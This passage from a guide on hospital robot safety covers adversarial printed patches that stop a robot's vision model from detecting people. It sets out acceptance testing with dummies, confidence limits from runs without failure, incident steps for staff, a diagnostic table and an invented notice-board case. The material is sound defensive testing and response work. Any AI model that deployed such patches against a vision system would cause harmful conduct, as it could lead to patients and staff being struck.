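2. A plain sheet, to show the effect of putting up paper.
3. A sheet of random colours, to show the effect of an unfamiliar pattern.
4. A printed patch of the same size, computed for the robot's own model.

The first condition can expose a problem with the dummy. Some detectors may not recognise it as a person, and a heat sensor won't detect it unless the dummy is warm. If the robot fails to recognise the dummy with no sheet present, testers can learn little from its results with a patch.

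The dummies should stand, sit in a wheelchair and lie on the floor, and one should have an arm extending into the robot's path above the plane the scanner covers. All the robot's safeguards stay on. The tester records any contact, the distance at which the robot starts to slow and whether the camera detected the dummy. Without the camera record, the tester could miss a failure of the vision model, because the scanner may still stop the robot every time.

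The hospital and supplier should agree beforehand on what counts as a failure and what happens after one. For example, the hospital could reject the robot if it makes any contact, but might only lower its speed limit if it slows down too late. If the supplier changes the software after a failure, the count of successful runs restarts from zero. With 60 runs in each of the four conditions and two minutes per run, the test takes eight hours. Afterwards, the tester must collect every copy of the patch, since one left behind could cause an accident.

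### What 60 runs without a failure prove

As noted earlier, n runs without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 3/n. The reason is that a robot that fails in a share p of encounters has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent runs without a failure. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 60 runs, the limit is 4.9%. A robot that fails in 4.9% of encounters would complete 60 runs without a failure about one time in 20. If such a robot met 40 people a day beside a patch, it would fail about twice a day.

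One failure in 60 runs raises the limit to about 7.7%. The limit is also much higher for any situation the tester tried only a few times. If ten of the 60 runs had a dummy on the floor and the robot succeeded in all ten, the upper limit on its failure rate for people on the floor is still 26%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Sixty identical runs past one sheet in the same light are closer to one test than to 60, so the tester should vary the lighting, the starting point, and the dummy's clothes and position. The result applies only to the patches and mix of conditions tested, and a new test is needed after any software update that changes the vision model.

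### During a suspected attack

The first person to notice the problem is likely to be a nurse or porter, so the first steps must not require technical knowledge.

1. **Protect people.** Press the emergency stop if the robot is moving towards someone, clear the area and treat anyone who is hurt. If another robot is about to pass the same place, stop it too.
2. **Bring the robot to its safe state.** This depends on the robot, as explained earlier. Staff may have to push a delivery robot out of the way.
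3. **Start the manual fallback.** Take urgent medicines and specimens out of the robot and tell the wards that are waiting for them.
4. **Photograph the scene before removing anything.** Take pictures from the height of the robot's camera and from several distances, including the lights, windows and anything else in view. Then put the suspect sheet flat in a folder, and note who took it down and when.
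5. **Hold other robots that may be exposed.** Start with those that have the same software and use public corridors. A robot with a different vision model may be able to continue.
6. **Call the supplier and the hospital's incident lead.** Nobody should restart the robot, update it or clean its lens until they have saved the images and logs.

Staff who follow this order may lose some evidence, for example if moving the robot overwrites its recordings. People's safety still comes first, and a good recording system saves the images when someone presses the emergency stop.

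If there are also signs of an intrusion, such as commands nobody remembers giving, the security team should cut the robot's network access once it is safely parked. There could be both a patch on the wall and a flaw in the robot's software.

### Finding the cause

The hospital should copy the robot's images, logs and settings, and record the versions of its software and vision model. It should also request footage from any security camera in the corridor before the camera system overwrites it. The footage may show who put up the sheet, and it provides a view of the corridor that doesn't depend on the robot. Investigators should note any difference between the robot's clock and the camera system's clock.

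| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computed patch | Failures begin when the sheet comes into view, and a copy causes them elsewhere | A random sheet of the same size causes as many failures |
| Harmless poster or glare | Failures also occur with random patterns, or only at certain times of day | Only one particular pattern causes failures |
| Dirty lens or a sticker on it | Only one robot fails, with a mark in the same place in every image | A robot with a clean lens fails at the same spot |
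| Software fault | Failures began after an update and occur in many places | The previous version fails on the same images |
| Intrusion | Unknown logins, changed settings, or robot images that do not match the security footage | Complete logs show no unusual access |

Investigators should change one thing at a time. The supplier can first run the saved images through the same software on a separate computer, which puts nobody at risk. It can then repeat the run with the suspect sheet covered in the images, or with an earlier software version. If the results suggest that the sheet caused the error, the next step is to test the robot in a closed area with a copy of the sheet. If the copy has no effect, the original may still be the cause, because the copier may have changed the colours.

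Another control is to cut up a copy and rearrange the squares. This keeps the colours but breaks up the design, so if the failures stop, the arrangement of the pattern probably mattered. That would not prove an attack, because an ordinary picture could also cause failures by accident. The hospital would need separate evidence of intent.

The hospital must also find out who was affected before anyone noticed the problem. The governance guide recommends identifying the patients and decisions involved, and the period of exposure. For a delivery robot, staff should look for late doses and unreported near misses. For a disinfection robot, they should check whether patients moved into rooms it had not finished disinfecting.

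### Returning to service and reporting

The Health Sector Coordinating Council sets conditions for returning an AI system to service. The organisation must find and fix the root cause, and test the model against its original benchmarks and on data that represent the period of the incident. Clinicians must check whether any patients need follow-up. For a robot, the test data should include images from the corridor, and the hospital should also run the robot in a closed area with a copy of the sheet.

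Retraining a model can be slow, so the hospital could reasonably let the robot return before the model is retrained if another safeguard prevents the harm, such as a lower speed limit or a scanner that covers a wider area. The supplier should confirm this change in writing, and the hospital should test it. If nobody can find the cause, the robot should stay out of areas where the same failure could injure someone.

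The hospital should tell the supplier on the first day, because other hospitals may have the same robot model. If the robot is a medical device, US reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803) give hospitals ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. These rules do not cover most delivery robots. The hospital may still have to report an injured employee to the workplace-safety authority, and it should call the police if it suspects a deliberate act. It can share a description of the incident through Health-ISAC but should not publish a clear picture of the patch, because other people could print it.

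### A hypothetical case: the robot and the notice board

Every detail of this example is invented. A hospital has four delivery robots that travel at 0.8 m/s. Each uses its camera to slow down near people, and a laser scanner stops it if anything is within 1 m directly ahead.

On Monday at 9:40, a nurse reports that robot 4 passed a patient at full speed. The patient was reading a notice board, just to the side of the area the scanner protects. At 11:15, a porter reports the same thing at the same board. Nobody is hurt either time, but the person answering the robot phone line notices the match and asks the ward to stop the robot.

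A nurse presses the emergency stop when the robot next approaches, and the robot saves its last 30 minutes of images. Staff push it into an alcove, and a porter delivers the antibiotics from its drawer. The incident lead takes the other three robots, which run the same software, out of service. One of them works only in a basement without public access, so it returns to work at 13:00 after facilities staff have walked its route.

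One of the seven sheets on the notice board is an A3 page with a bright pattern and no department's name. It is not in Friday's photograph of the board. Staff photograph the board from 4, 3, 2 and 1 m, then put the page in a folder. They still have two other possible causes to investigate, because the supplier updated all four robots on Friday evening and robot 4 has a smear on its lens.

On Tuesday, the supplier examines 48 saved images in which both the page and a person are visible. The detector missed the person in 41 of them, compared with three of 50 images from elsewhere in the corridor. When the supplier covers the page with grey, the detector misses the person in five of the 48. The previous software version misses the person in 40 of the uncovered images, so the update is not the main cause. Robot 2, which has a clean lens, also missed people beside the board. The security team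 finds no unusual logins or changed settings.

The 48 images come from only three approaches, so they are not independent trials. On Wednesday, the hospital and supplier therefore run robot 4 past a dummy in a closed area, 20 times in each condition. The robot slows in all 20 runs with no sheet, all 20 with a plain sheet, 19 with a random sheet and six with a copy of the page. This is strong evidence that the page's design causes the failures. Security footage shows a visitor pinning up the page on Saturday but not why, so the hospital records a suspected attack and informs the police.

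Retraining the model will take several weeks. Until then, the supplier limits the robots to 0.4 m/s in public corridors, whatever the camera detects, and widens the area that the scanner protects. With a half-second delay and the braking used in earlier examples, a robot now stops in 0.28 m instead of 0.72 m. It touches no dummies in 60 varied runs past copies of the page, but the true contact rate under those conditions could still be as high as 4.9%. The hospital therefore sends a staff member with each robot for the first two weeks.

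The robots return to the corridor the following Monday. The speed limit stays in place until the retrained model passes a new acceptance test, which includes patches computed for that model as well as the page from the notice board.
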